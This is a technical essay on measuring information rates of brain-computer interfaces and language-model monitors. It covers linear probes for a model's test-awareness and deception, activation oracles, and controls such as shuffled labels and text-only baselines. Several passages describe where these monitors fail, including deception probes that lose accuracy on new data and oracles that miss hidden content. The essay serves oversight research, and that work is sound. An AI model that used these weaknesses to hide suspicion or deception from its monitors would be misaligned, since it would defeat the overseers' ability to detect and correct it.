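Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, measured how letter probabilities affect the estimated information rate of brain-computer spellers, in which users choose letters one at a time from a flashing grid. For one speller, the standard formula gave 33.15 bits per minute. Accounting for how often each letter occurs in English lowered the estimate to 26.44, and accounting for the two preceding letters lowered it to 15.65.

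The correction can also change which system looks better. In one of the studies that Speier and colleagues reanalyzed, the standard formula gave 19.28 bits per minute for a plain speller and 17.85 for one that predicted words. Including letter frequencies and context reversed the order, with 12.71 for the predictive speller and 7.51 for the plain one. In six of the eleven studies, the choice of measure could have changed the conclusion.

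Speech prostheses have become much more accurate since 2023. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, T15, who used a 256-electrode implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. In tests with a 125,000-word vocabulary, accuracy exceeded 99% when he voiced the words as best he could. When he only mouthed them, which he found less tiring, he was much faster but accuracy fell to 96.5%. The table applies the formula to these results and compares the calculated values with the ceiling of 6.2 to 7.7 bits per word.

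| Participant and manner of speaking | Word errors | Words per minute | Formula, bits per second | Ceiling for English, bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T12, voiced, 2023 | 23.8% | 62 | 12.5 | 6.4–8.0 |
| T15, 2024 | 2.5% | 31.6 | 8.6 | 3.2–4.1 |
| T15, voiced, 2026 | 1% | 30.6 | 8.5 | 3.1–3.9 |
| T15, mouthed, 2026 | 3.5% | 49.7 | 13.4 | 5.1–6.4 |

The formula's estimate exceeds the ceiling in every row. Its bias toward large vocabularies is even clearer for inner speech, where participants only imagine the words. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports error rates of 14% to 33% with a 50-word vocabulary and 26% to 54% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The formula gives 6.8 bits per word for the decoder that got 54% of words wrong, which is more than the 5.6 it would give a perfect 50-word decoder.

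Natural speech, a common point of comparison, carries about 39 bits per second. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading short texts in 17 languages and multiplied each speaker's syllables per second by the average information in a syllable of that language. Syllables carried from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese, but speakers of languages with more information per syllable spoke more slowly, so the rates clustered around a mean of 39.15 bits per second.

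The figure of 39 bits per second also ignores most of the context, because Coupé and colleagues calculated how predictable a syllable is from only the preceding syllable of the same word. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words per minute, according to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. At 6.2 to 7.7 bits per word, that is only 16 to 21 bits per second. T12's ceiling of 6.4 to 8.0 bits per second therefore shouldn't be compared with the 39, since the two figures allow for different amounts of context.

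*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) discusses an even lower rate, Zheng and Meister's estimate that people act on about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and memorizing. The estimate counts only distinctions that change the outcome, so pressing a key harder adds nothing. Jiang warns against confusing such rates with the capacity of the recording equipment, because an interface can record a huge amount of neural data and yield little information about the task. The 2.1 million bits that Llama-3.1-8B produces per token are also a recording capacity.

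### Information from the full confusion table

A better method drops all three of the formula's assumptions. One makes a table with a row for each true item and a column for each possible report, and counts how often each combination occurs. Dividing the counts by their total gives the probabilities p(x,y), and the mutual information is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))].

This calculation counts the information that errors carry. If a decoder often mistakes "b" for "p" but for no other letter, its wrong reports still leave only two candidates. The standard formula treats the same error as if the correct letter could be any letter. T12's decoder mostly confused sounds that the mouth forms in similar ways.

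Mutual information requires a lot of data because the number of cells in the table grows with the square of the number of items. Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, found that spellers typically offered 36 characters, which makes a table of 1,296 cells, while studies based their results on an average of 30 selections. They therefore recommend mutual information only where there is enough data to fill the table, and the standard formula otherwise.

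Too little data makes the mutual information come out too high. Suppose someone makes 30 selections of 30 different letters, and a decoder that guesses at random happens to report 30 different letters too. Each letter then occurs with exactly one report, so the table looks like a perfect code and the calculation gives log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. The true value is zero. For larger samples, the average excess is approximately

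(R−1)(C−1) / (2n ln 2) bits,

where R is the number of rows, C the number of columns and n the number of cases. Getting it below 0.1 bits takes about 17,000 words for a 50-word vocabulary. A 125,000-word vocabulary has a table of 15.6 billion cells, and T15 communicated fewer than 2 million words in nearly two years.

A practical correction is to shuffle the true labels at random, which removes any real connection with the reports, and calculate the mutual information again. The average over many shuffles estimates the excess and can be subtracted from the original result. This works well when the excess is small, but not when the table is nearly empty.

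If the table is out of reach, *Fano's inequality* gives a guaranteed minimum from the error rate alone. For an error rate e,

H(X|Y) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(N−1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability e. The information is therefore at least H(X) − h(e) − e log₂(N−1). When all items are equally likely, H(X) is log₂ N and this minimum is exactly the standard formula. For such items, then, the formula can only understate the information, since any pattern in the errors adds to it. The overstatement for real language comes from using log₂ N where H(X) is much smaller.

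For T12's large vocabulary, the errors could remove up to 4.8 bits per word. If English carries 6.2 bits per word, the decoder conveyed between 1.3 and 6.2 bits per word, and narrowing that range would require knowing the pattern of errors. T15's errors when mouthing words could remove at most 0.8 bits per word, which leaves between 5.3 and 6.2. On the same assumption, mouthing conveyed at least 4.4 bits per second and voicing at most 3.1, so mouthing conveyed more information per second whatever the pattern of errors, even though it was decoded less accurately. These figures describe how well the displayed text matched the intended words, and part of that match comes from the decoder's own language model.

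### A probe for a rare property

Monitors for language models usually look for something uncommon, and here the standard formula fails badly. Take a probe for whether a model suspects that it is being tested. In this illustrative example, the model has the suspicion in 1% of sessions, and the probe flags 90% of those sessions and 1% of the others. In 10,000 sessions, the expected counts are:

| | Flag | No flag |
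|---|---|---|
| Model suspects a test | 90 | 10 |
| Model does not suspect a test | 99 | 9,801 |

Before anyone looks at the probe, the uncertainty is 0.081 bits per session. After a flag, the chance that the model suspects a test is 90 in 189, or 48%, so the uncertainty is almost a full bit. A flag thus leaves an observer less certain than before, though with much better reason to look closely. After no flag, the chance is about 1 in 1,000 and the uncertainty is 0.0116 bits. Flags occur in 1.89% of sessions, so the average uncertainty that remains is

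0.0189 × 0.998 + 0.9811 × 0.0116 ≈ 0.030 bits.

The probe therefore conveys 0.081 − 0.030 = 0.051 bits per session, or 63% of what there is to know about this property.

The readout's accuracy is 98.9%. With N = 2, the standard formula converts that to 0.91 bits, eleven times the property's entropy. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the information that is below zero, so 98.9% accuracy on so rare a property doesn't guarantee that the readout carries any information about it.

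The table also shows that reducing the probe's false alarms to 0.1% of the sessions without a case would help more than catching the tenth of cases it now misses. The probe would convey 0.065 bits with the first change and 0.061 bits with the second.

The result depends on how common the property is. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the probe conveys 0.65 bits per session if the model suspects a test in 30% of sessions, and 0.72 if it does so in half of them. Researchers often test probes on balanced sets, where half the cases have the property, because rare cases are hard to collect. Balanced sets are a sensible way to measure the two error rates, but the 0.72 bits apply only to the balanced set. To find the rate in ordinary use, one has to reweight the table's rows to the frequency expected there. Since nobody knows exactly how often a model suspects a test, reports should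 give the result for several plausible frequencies.

### Adding up several probes and many tokens

A team with ten probes may want to add their rates together. This is correct if the properties are independent of one another and each probe responds only to its own. Otherwise the rule for two reports on the same property is

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁),

where the last term is the information that the second report provides to someone who already has the first. If two probes always agree, that term is zero.

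Suppose the team adds a second probe for whether the model suspects a test, with the same error rates as the first, and the two make their mistakes independently. Together they provide 0.070 bits per session, of which the second probe contributes only 0.019. Adding their separate rates would give 0.101 bits, more than the 0.081 available. In practice the second probe would probably contribute less than 0.019, because two probes trained on the same examples tend to fail on the same sessions.

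Two probes can also provide more information together than separately. Suppose one probe reads whether a model believes a statement and another reads whether it is about to assert that statement. The model is lying when the two readings differ. If the model believes the statement half the time, asserts it half the time, and lies half the time, neither probe alone provides any information about lying. Together they provide one bit per statement, but a team that ranked its probes by their individual rates would discard both.

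A model that suspects a test at one token probably still suspects it at the next. If the suspicion lasts for a whole session of 1,000 tokens, multiplying 0.051 bits per token by 1,000 gives 51 bits, although the session contains at most one yes-or-no fact, which carries no more than one bit. Bits per session are therefore the right measure for a state that lasts, while bits per token suit content that changes from token to token. Bits per second are less useful for language models than for people, because a model's speed depends on the hardware it runs on.

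*Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* estimates the information in a drawing by calculating the bits per pixel from the share of pixels that match the intended picture, then multiplying by the number of pixels. This can overstate the total because it assumes that pixels are independent and that black and white are equally common. If a line drawing is 95% white, a blank sheet matches 95% of it and would score 0.71 bits per pixel, though it conveys nothing about the drawing.

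### Information that a given reader can use

A confusion table measures what one probe conveys. Another probe might get much more out of the same activation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this dependence on the reader part of the definition of information. One first chooses a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction rules that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. Each rule assigns probabilities to the possible values of a property S, either from an activation A or from no input at all. The score of a rule is its average surprise, −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value. If H_V(S|A) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the family achieves with the activation, and H_V(S) the lowest without it, then the *V-information*, or usable information, is

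I_V(A → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|A).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear rules whose predictions have Gaussian error with a fixed variance, it equals the fraction of variance explained multiplied by the total variance of S. The fraction of variance explained is therefore a measure of usable information for a reader limited to linear prediction.

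Computation cannot increase ordinary mutual information, but it can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains practically no usable information about the sender's plans for a reader with only ordinary language skills. Decrypting the message creates usable information without adding any information in Shannon's sense. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly notes that a well-chosen feature of a dataset makes existing information easier to use. Likewise, a language model's activations can provide usable information beyond that in the text and weights from which they are computed.

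The definition also explains why a stronger reader can extract more information. Suppose an activation contains one number for what the model believes, +1 for true and −1 for false, and another, coded the same way, for what it is about to assert. As before, the model is lying when the two numbers differ. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers, and no choice of weights separates lies from honest statements, so its usable information is zero. A reader that multiplies the numbers gets −1 for every lie and +1 for every honest statement, so it extracts the full bit.

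Adding rules to the family never raises the average surprise of its best rule. If both the original and the larger family include a rule that gives the property's base rate as its prediction, the larger one never has less usable information. This advantage may not show up in practice, because a complex reader needs more examples and can memorize chance patterns in its training data. It can also work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the activation, which has to be checked separately.

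Usable information is fairly easy to estimate. One trains the reader on part of the data, measures its average surprise on the rest, and subtracts that from the average surprise of a baseline that uses only the property's frequency. A badly trained reader scores too low on new data, so this estimate tends to be too low, whereas an estimate from a sparse confusion table is biased upward. For reasonably simple families of readers, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

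Direct estimates of Shannon information from high-dimensional activations are much less reliable. One popular method can't return more than the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at a time, so with batches of 1,024 its estimate can't exceed 10 bits, however much information there is. The variance of another method grows at least exponentially with the amount of information being measured. Interpreting an estimate therefore requires knowing which method produced it.

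A probe gives a probability, and turning it into a flag discards the difference between 51% and 99%. Average surprise keeps that difference, so it may show more information than the same probe's confusion table if the probabilities are well calibrated.

For overlapping readouts, the measure has a conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as what one variable offers about a property beyond what another variable offers. To test whether a sparse dictionary adds anything to an existing probe, a team can train one predictor on the probe's score alone and another on the score plus the dictionary's features. The dictionary's contribution is how much lower the second predictor's average surprise is than the first's on new data.

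### Measurements layer by layer

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how training a language model on a text changes what its activations reveal about that text. At each layer, they compared a linear probe trained to predict the correct next token with the model's own unembedding, applied as in a logit lens. They scored both against a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Their main experiments used mathematics problems and Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

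Before any further training, the probe already beat the baseline in the early layers, and its advantage grew with depth until it leveled off. The lens began below the baseline and caught up only in later layers. In the early layers, the same activations therefore gave a positive rate with the probe and a negative rate with the lens. The lens can have a negative rate because it is a fixed rule. It cannot ignore the activation and fall back on the overall frequencies, which the definition by Xu and colleagues requires a reader to be able to do. The lens scores poorly in the early layers because their activations are not yet in the format that the unembedding requires, so the low score is not evidence that those layers lack the information.

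Dai and colleagues tested how the information available to the probe and the lens changed under ordinary fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning methods designed to expose which texts a model was trained on. Across all of these methods, the information available to the probe changed by at most 0.10 nats (0.14 bits) per token, while the information available to the lens fell by up to 0.83 nats (1.2 bits) under reinforcement learning. A monitor based on the lens could therefore lose much of its information rate after an update that barely affects a linear probe. The probe gives only a lower bound on the available information, because Dai and colleagues restricted its complexity.

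Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, measured how much information a model's activations contain, without first choosing a property to read. They ran 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model, and recorded activations at each layer and at token positions from 1 to 1,024. For each layer and position, they trained an autoencoder that rewrites an activation as a string of zeros and ones, using as few bits as it can while still reconstructing the activation. They added up the entropies of the individual digits to get the measurement. The method gave the correct entropy on artificial data whose entropy was known.

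In the language model, the entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then leveled off. Deeper layers reached higher entropy and leveled off later. Cho and colleagues infer that each layer has a fixed bandwidth, beyond which it discards or distorts information about the text. That is plausible, but the plateau could also come from the autoencoder, which reconstructs real activations only approximately. Adding up the digits' entropies also overstates the total if the digits still depend on each other after training.

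When the model judged the sentiment of a sentence, adding more worked examples to the prompt lowered the entropy at the last token, even though it made the prompt longer and the answers better. Cho and colleagues suggest that the examples help the model remove information irrelevant to the task. If so, lower entropy does not necessarily mean that a monitor has less to find.

These studies measure next-token information and total entropy, so they don't give a rate for a model's suspicion that it is being tested or its intention to deceive. A team that needs those rates has to measure them itself.

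### A procedure for measuring the rate

1. Define the property or list of contents to read, and choose the unit: a token, a decision or a session. For a state that lasts, use the session.
2. Estimate how common each content is in ordinary use. If this is uncertain, choose a low, a middle and a high value. Calculate the entropy H(X) for each, which is the most that any readout could convey.
3. Choose the kind of reader, such as a linear probe, and train it. Set its threshold before testing.
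4. Run it on new sessions in which the true content is known. Keep all tokens from one session on the same side of the split between training and testing.
5. Enter the results in a confusion table, reweight the rows to the frequencies from step 2, and calculate the mutual information. If the readout gives probabilities, calculate the reduction in average surprise as well, with the same weights.
6. Shuffle the true labels many times, repeat the table calculation, and subtract the average result. Resample whole sessions to get a margin of error.
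7. If the table has too many empty cells, merge similar items, or report the minimum from Fano's inequality together with H(X) as the maximum.
8. For several readouts, measure the information they convey jointly, or add them one at a time and count only what each contributes beyond the earlier ones.
9. Repeat the measurement with a stronger reader. If the rate rises, the first reader was missing information that the activations contain.
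10. Report the bits per unit, the share of H(X), the assumed frequencies, the kind of reader and the number of cases of each content. For the example probe, the result would read: "0.051 of 0.081 bits per session, at a frequency of 1%, with a linear probe".

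## Checking that the information comes from the model's state

A figure such as 0.051 bits per session measures how well a readout's reports match the truth, but reports can match without drawing on the model's state. A probe may have memorized its examples, and a verbal reader's reports may come from general knowledge or from what anyone could see in the text. The six controls below test for these and other problems, starting with the easiest to run, because a readout that fails an early control rarely needs the rest.

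### Chance and shuffled labels

The simplest comparison is with a rule that ignores the activations and always gives the more common answer. Such a rule can be highly accurate. For example, a probe that never raises a flag is right 99% of the time if only 1% of cases have the property. Many studies therefore report the *AUROC* instead of accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that a readout gives a higher score to a random case with the property than to a random case without it. Chance is 0.5, however common the property is, and a perfect readout gets 1.

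The next step is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it again. The score should fall to chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes tracked whether a running count was odd or even. They were right at least 99.97% of the time with the real labels, and between 49.8% and 50.2% of the time with shuffled ones. A shuffled score well above chance means that information is leaking between the training and test data, for instance because both contain tokens from the same session.

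When examples come in groups, the shuffle must give every example in a group the same new label. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 versions of a small model, each of which hid one of five secret words. Probes identified the word almost perfectly, even while the model was answering unrelated requests. But as Bersia and Gaintseva point out, a probe could have recognized the version instead of the word, because examples from each version appeared in both the training and the test data. Shuffling the words across individual examples would not expose this, but reassigning them at random among the 20 versions would, because a probe that recognizes versions would still score close to 100%.

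### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this idea into a standard test. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the *control task*, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

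| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the one with a hidden layer could have learned almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. It even did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%) when the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's part-of-speech selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

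Linear probes can memorize too. A linear probe on a residual stream 5,000 numbers wide can fit any labels on 5,000 training examples if the activations are linearly independent, as they usually are. Perfect accuracy on the training sessions therefore doesn't show that the probe has found the information in the model's state.

Random labels should be assigned so that a control probe can use the same shortcut the real probe might be using. For a test-awareness probe, one could give each test scenario a random label to measure how well the probe recognizes scenarios. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation copied from a chain of thought would help the model answer correctly. Activations from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore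 trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned randomly assigned parts of speech with 74% accuracy, although other tests suggested that it relied on the activations more than competing probes did. Activations usually encode which word is present, which is enough for a probe to learn random labels, so the control's assumption that they contain nothing helpful is usually wrong. The same problem affects a result in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, where Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models. In early layers, probes identified a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", with 80–100% accuracy but almost no selectivity.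 Li and Subramani attribute the accuracy mostly to surface correlations. However, a word nearly always determines its base form, so a layer that encodes the word would let a probe learn the real and random labels equally well.

### The reader's prior knowledge

Readouts that produce text contain a language model, whose training can supply information that isn't in the activations. Brain decoders have the same weakness. In 2023, Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas published a decoder that reconstructs the story a person is hearing in an fMRI scanner. A small language model, GPT-1, proposes the next words, and a second model predicts how the brain would respond to each candidate. The decoder keeps the candidates whose predicted responses best match the recording. Its output is reasonably fluent English whatever the recording contains.

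In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this decoder on random numbers instead of brain data. It scored about 0.79 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. The original decoder scored about 0.81 with real brain data, according to Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) in *The Capacity of Thought*. The two scores come from different tasks and stories, so the comparison is rough, but most of the 0.81 doesn't depend on brain data.

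The decoder still gets information from the brain data, although its raw score shows this poorly. In *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024) defined chance as the score of text that the language model generates without brain data. A decoder of the 2023 kind scored 16 standard deviations above chance, and an improved one scored 23 above. In one participant, the improved model of brain responses also picked the right stretch of the story from more than 140,000 alternatives for over 30% of the two-second scans.

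Other systems do no better with brain data than without it. Suvakovic and colleagues fed fMRI data directly into a language model, which picked the correct next word from 100 candidates 42.86% of the time, compared with about 43% when the brain data was set to zero. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) found that systems that decode text from scalp recordings (EEG) scored the same on random noise. Their evaluations had used *teacher forcing*, which supplies the correct previous word at every step and had at least tripled the scores. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems still depend on it. *Brain-CLIPLM* takes a more modest approach, decoding only keywords from the EEG and having a language model write the sentence. It reports more sentence-specific information than the language model provides alone.

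Realistic output is also no evidence that the information comes from the model's state. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) describes why people are tempted to infer that a realistic picture decoded from brain activity is probably faithful, since a faithful one would look realistic. This inference fails when a generator makes every picture look realistic. Zhang, Liang and Zhou note in *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) that researchers have obtained convincing pictures even from randomized brain data by generating many and keeping the best.

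*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in verbal readers. The researchers trained a language model on biographies of imaginary people, then had a reader answer questions from its activations. The reader named a person's country correctly 72% of the time when countries were typical of people's names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the countries before training. They also taught facts about imaginary people to the readers but not to the model under study. Two readers then answered 12–50% of the questions about these people correctly, depending on the topic, though the answers could not have come from the model's activations.

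This control gives the reader the same question with activations from a different session. These are a better substitute than zeros, which may not have appeared in the reader's training and which it may handle badly for that reason alone. If the score barely changes, the reader is answering from prior knowledge. The test is stricter when the two sessions are of the same kind, because the reader then has to detect something specific to the original session. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar within-category comparison for imagined pictures.

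### A text-only baseline

A reader's output can depend on the activations and still contain only information that is in the text. Activations encode nearby words, so a verbal reader can reconstruct the text from them and answer from that, which researchers call *text inversion*. To rule this out, researchers have to show that the reader outperforms a comparable model given only the text.

Many verbal readers do no better than a model that sees only the text. Li and colleagues tested readers on questions that earlier studies had used as evidence that they work, such as which currency a country uses. With activations from Llama 3.1, the better of two readers got 64% right, as did the same model given only the text. With Ministral, another small open model, the reader got 61% and the text-only model got 68%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. A language model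 that saw only this imperfect reconstruction matched the reader on most of the topics.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested activation oracles more directly in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They gave a model two versions of each problem, one of which lacked information needed to solve it. They picked 54 neutral snippets from the model's answers, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear in an answer to either version. The words were identical, but the model's situation differed. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

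In another test, the researchers asked the oracle to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, but only about 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. The oracle clearly passed one test, in which the researchers pushed a model toward talking like a pirate so slightly that its output hardly changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a text-only reader did not.

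A poor result may also reflect how the researchers used the oracle. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles often answer "No" by default. An oracle asked whether a user's opinion had swayed a model was right only 50% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.83, however, so it had the information, but its threshold for answering "Yes" was badly placed. More input also helped. When explaining why a model was about to change course, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from one token's activations and 2.10 from the last 50 tokens, which was better than a text-only model.

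The baseline should be as large as the reader, have similar training, and receive all the input the monitored model received, including hidden instructions. For simple probes, a classifier that uses word counts is a useful minimum. Dai and colleagues used one when they probed whether a text had been in a model's training data. They counted a probe as informative only if it beat the word-count classifier and fell to chance when the labels were shuffled.

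### Present or used

A property can be decodable from a model's activations even if it plays no part in what the model does. The secret words that Bersia and Gaintseva studied left a trace in the activations even when the model was answering an unrelated request.

One test, used by Dai and colleagues, compares a trained probe with the model's own unembedding. They call what the probe can read about the next token *decodable* information, and what the unembedding can read *used* information. If there is more decodable than used information, the layer holds information that the output step cannot yet read. After one kind of reinforcement learning, the used information at the last layer was better preserved for texts from the model's training data than for other texts, by about 0.2 nats (0.3 bits) per token. The decodable information showed no comparable difference, so a probe alone would have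 missed the effect.

The name "used" slightly overstates what this quantity measures, because later layers may transform information that the unembedding can't read and then use it heavily. The comparison also covers only the next token, whereas a suspicion may affect a decision much later.

Researchers can test this more directly by changing the model's activations. For example, they can copy activations from a session in which the model suspects it is being tested into a matching session in which it doesn't. If the suspicion makes the model cautious, the model should become more cautious in the second session. Researchers also need to compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction, because any large change can disrupt a model.

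If the intervention changes nothing, the model may not use the property, or the intervention may have missed part of it. A model can encode a property in several directions, so removing one may leave the rest intact. *Refit the Probe* warns that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the property, and proposes training a new probe after the removal. If the new probe still finds the property, the removal was incomplete.

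A test that changes the model's activations also has to measure the effect on the model's behavior. Li and Subramani shifted activations from one grammatical form toward another, such as from "jumped" to "jumping", and usually succeeded. But they judged success by whether their own probe's reading changed, so the result doesn't show that the model would have written a different word.

Verbal readers can also fail to report information that they contain. In Bersia and Gaintseva's most favorable setting, an activation oracle that had not been trained on word-hiding models named the secret word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model that was hiding the same word named it in only 35%, although probes could still find the word inside them.

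### New data

A probe that passes all these controls may still work only on data like its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes. Three had an AUROC of 1.000 on the kind of data used to train them. On two new datasets combined, the highest AUROC was 0.722, and one probe's fell from 0.996 to 0.571.

If the scores for honest and deceptive cases follow bell curves of equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about half of the deceptive cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.722 catches about 7% at the same rate.

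The loss differed greatly between the two new datasets. Four of the five probes stayed above 0.95 on one, but the best probe scored 0.706 on the other, which involved role-playing. In the training data and the easier dataset, the answers were identical, and the instructions determined whether they were deceptive. A text-only reader that saw the instructions could also have separated those cases, so the fourth control would have raised doubts before anyone collected new data. In the role-playing dataset, the deception was in the content of the answer. An earlier probe from Apollo Research, on a much larger model, scored 0.964 on the role-playing dataset, so such losses are not inevitable.

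Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the wording of the instructions used to create the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They argue for separate probes for separate kinds of deception. A single improved probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger gain came from choosing probes with the results already known, though tests on synthetic data suggest that a team that knew the kind of deception in advance could achieve it.

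Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also found that existing probes for cyberattack requests performed poorly when inputs went from short to long. New probe designs solved that problem, but broad reliability also required varied training data. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work. It is best to report a probe's score separately for each change of topic, format and length, since an average can hide a change on which the probe fails completely.

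### The noise ceiling and what replaces it

When neuroscientists play the same story to someone twice, they get two different recordings. If S is the part of the variance that repeats and N the part that doesn't, even a perfect model of the brain's response to the story explains at most

S / (S + N)

of the variance in one recording. This limit is the *noise ceiling*. If S and N are equal, explaining 50% is a perfect result. Researchers estimate the ceiling from repeated recordings. Antonello and colleagues replaced their model's predictions with the average response from nine other hearings of the same story and gained 2.7 bits per scan. Their model therefore still had room to improve, and noise was not the only thing holding it back.

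Because a language model's activations are repeatable, N is close to zero and the ceiling is almost 100%. Labeling errors can still make a perfect score impossible. If the labels are wrong in a random 5% of sessions, a perfect reader scores 95%. Having two people label the same sessions independently gives an idea of how common these errors are. Random sampling also limits the score when the reader predicts what the model will do. If the model opens the password file in 70% of reruns from the same point, no reader can predict its choice there with more than 70% accuracy. Rerunning the model many times from each point measures that limit.

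The reader itself may limit the results. One can check this by making its task as easy as possible. Mayo and colleagues gave two picture decoders the correct internal description of each picture instead of one decoded from the brain, and the decoders still scored surprisingly low. The equivalent test for an activation oracle uses sessions in which the model has just stated the content outright. An oracle that fails this test provides no evidence about subtler sessions.

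### How a 95% accuracy can shrink

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions, a model suspects a test in 700. A team asks an activation oracle whether the model suspects a test in each session, and the oracle is right in 950. The team's question briefly describes the task, and some tasks look more like tests than others.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Oracle's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" (control 1) | 70% | 25 points |
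| Same oracle, activations from another session (control 3) | 80% | 15 points |
| Comparable model that reads only the text (control 4) | 91% | 4 points |

The activations therefore add 4 percentage points of accuracy to what a comparable model achieves from the text alone. That is still useful, since the oracle makes 50 errors and the text-only model makes 90. Suppose the oracle is right in 60 of the 90 sessions that the text-only model gets wrong, and wrong in 20 that the text-only model gets right. The margin of error on the 4-point gain is then about 1.7 points either way. With 100 sessions and the same percentages, it would be about 5.5 points, so the whole gain could be due to chance.

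## Estimating how many concepts a readout can tell apart

An activation oracle that passes all of these controls on one question may still be unable to distinguish a suspicion of being tested from a dozen related thoughts. A readout's vocabulary is the number of contents it can tell apart at a stated accuracy. This is easy to confuse with the number of entries the readout lists, or with the number of concepts the model has, which is unknown. In a sparse dictionary with 131,072 features, some features may be near-duplicates, and the model may have many concepts for which the dictionary has no entry.

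*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests dictionaries on artificial activations with known features, includes a measure called uniqueness. The benchmark matches each dictionary entry to the true feature it most resembles, then divides the number of different features matched by the number of entries. If 1,000 entries match only 600 different features, the uniqueness is 60%. Uniqueness doesn't count features that no entry matches, so it would be 60% whether the model had 700 features or 7 million.

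### The identification test

Neuroscientists measure how many items a decoder can tell apart by having it pick the true one from larger and larger sets of candidates. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) recorded fMRI scans of two people looking at 1,750 photographs. For each small volume of visual cortex, they fitted a model of how it responds to the position, orientation and fineness of the detail in a picture. They then showed the participants 120 new photographs and predicted the activity each would cause. For each recording, they chose the photograph whose predicted activity matched it best. They identified 92% of the photographs for one participant and 72% for the other, compared with 0.8% expected from guessing.

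The decoder's accuracy for the first participant fell only from 92% with 100 candidate pictures to 82% with 1,000. The formula for equally likely items implies that the decoder conveyed at least 5.7 bits per picture with the smaller set and at least 7.5 with the larger. A choice among 100 items carries at most 6.6 bits, so the smaller test could not have shown that the decoder can convey 7.5.

Kay and colleagues extrapolated that accuracy for this participant would stay above 10% up to about 200 billion pictures. That estimate is unreliable because two curves that pass through both measured points reach 10% at very different numbers of pictures. If accuracy drops by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in pictures, it reaches 10% at about 16 billion. If it drops by the same proportion each time, it reaches 10% at about 10²¹.

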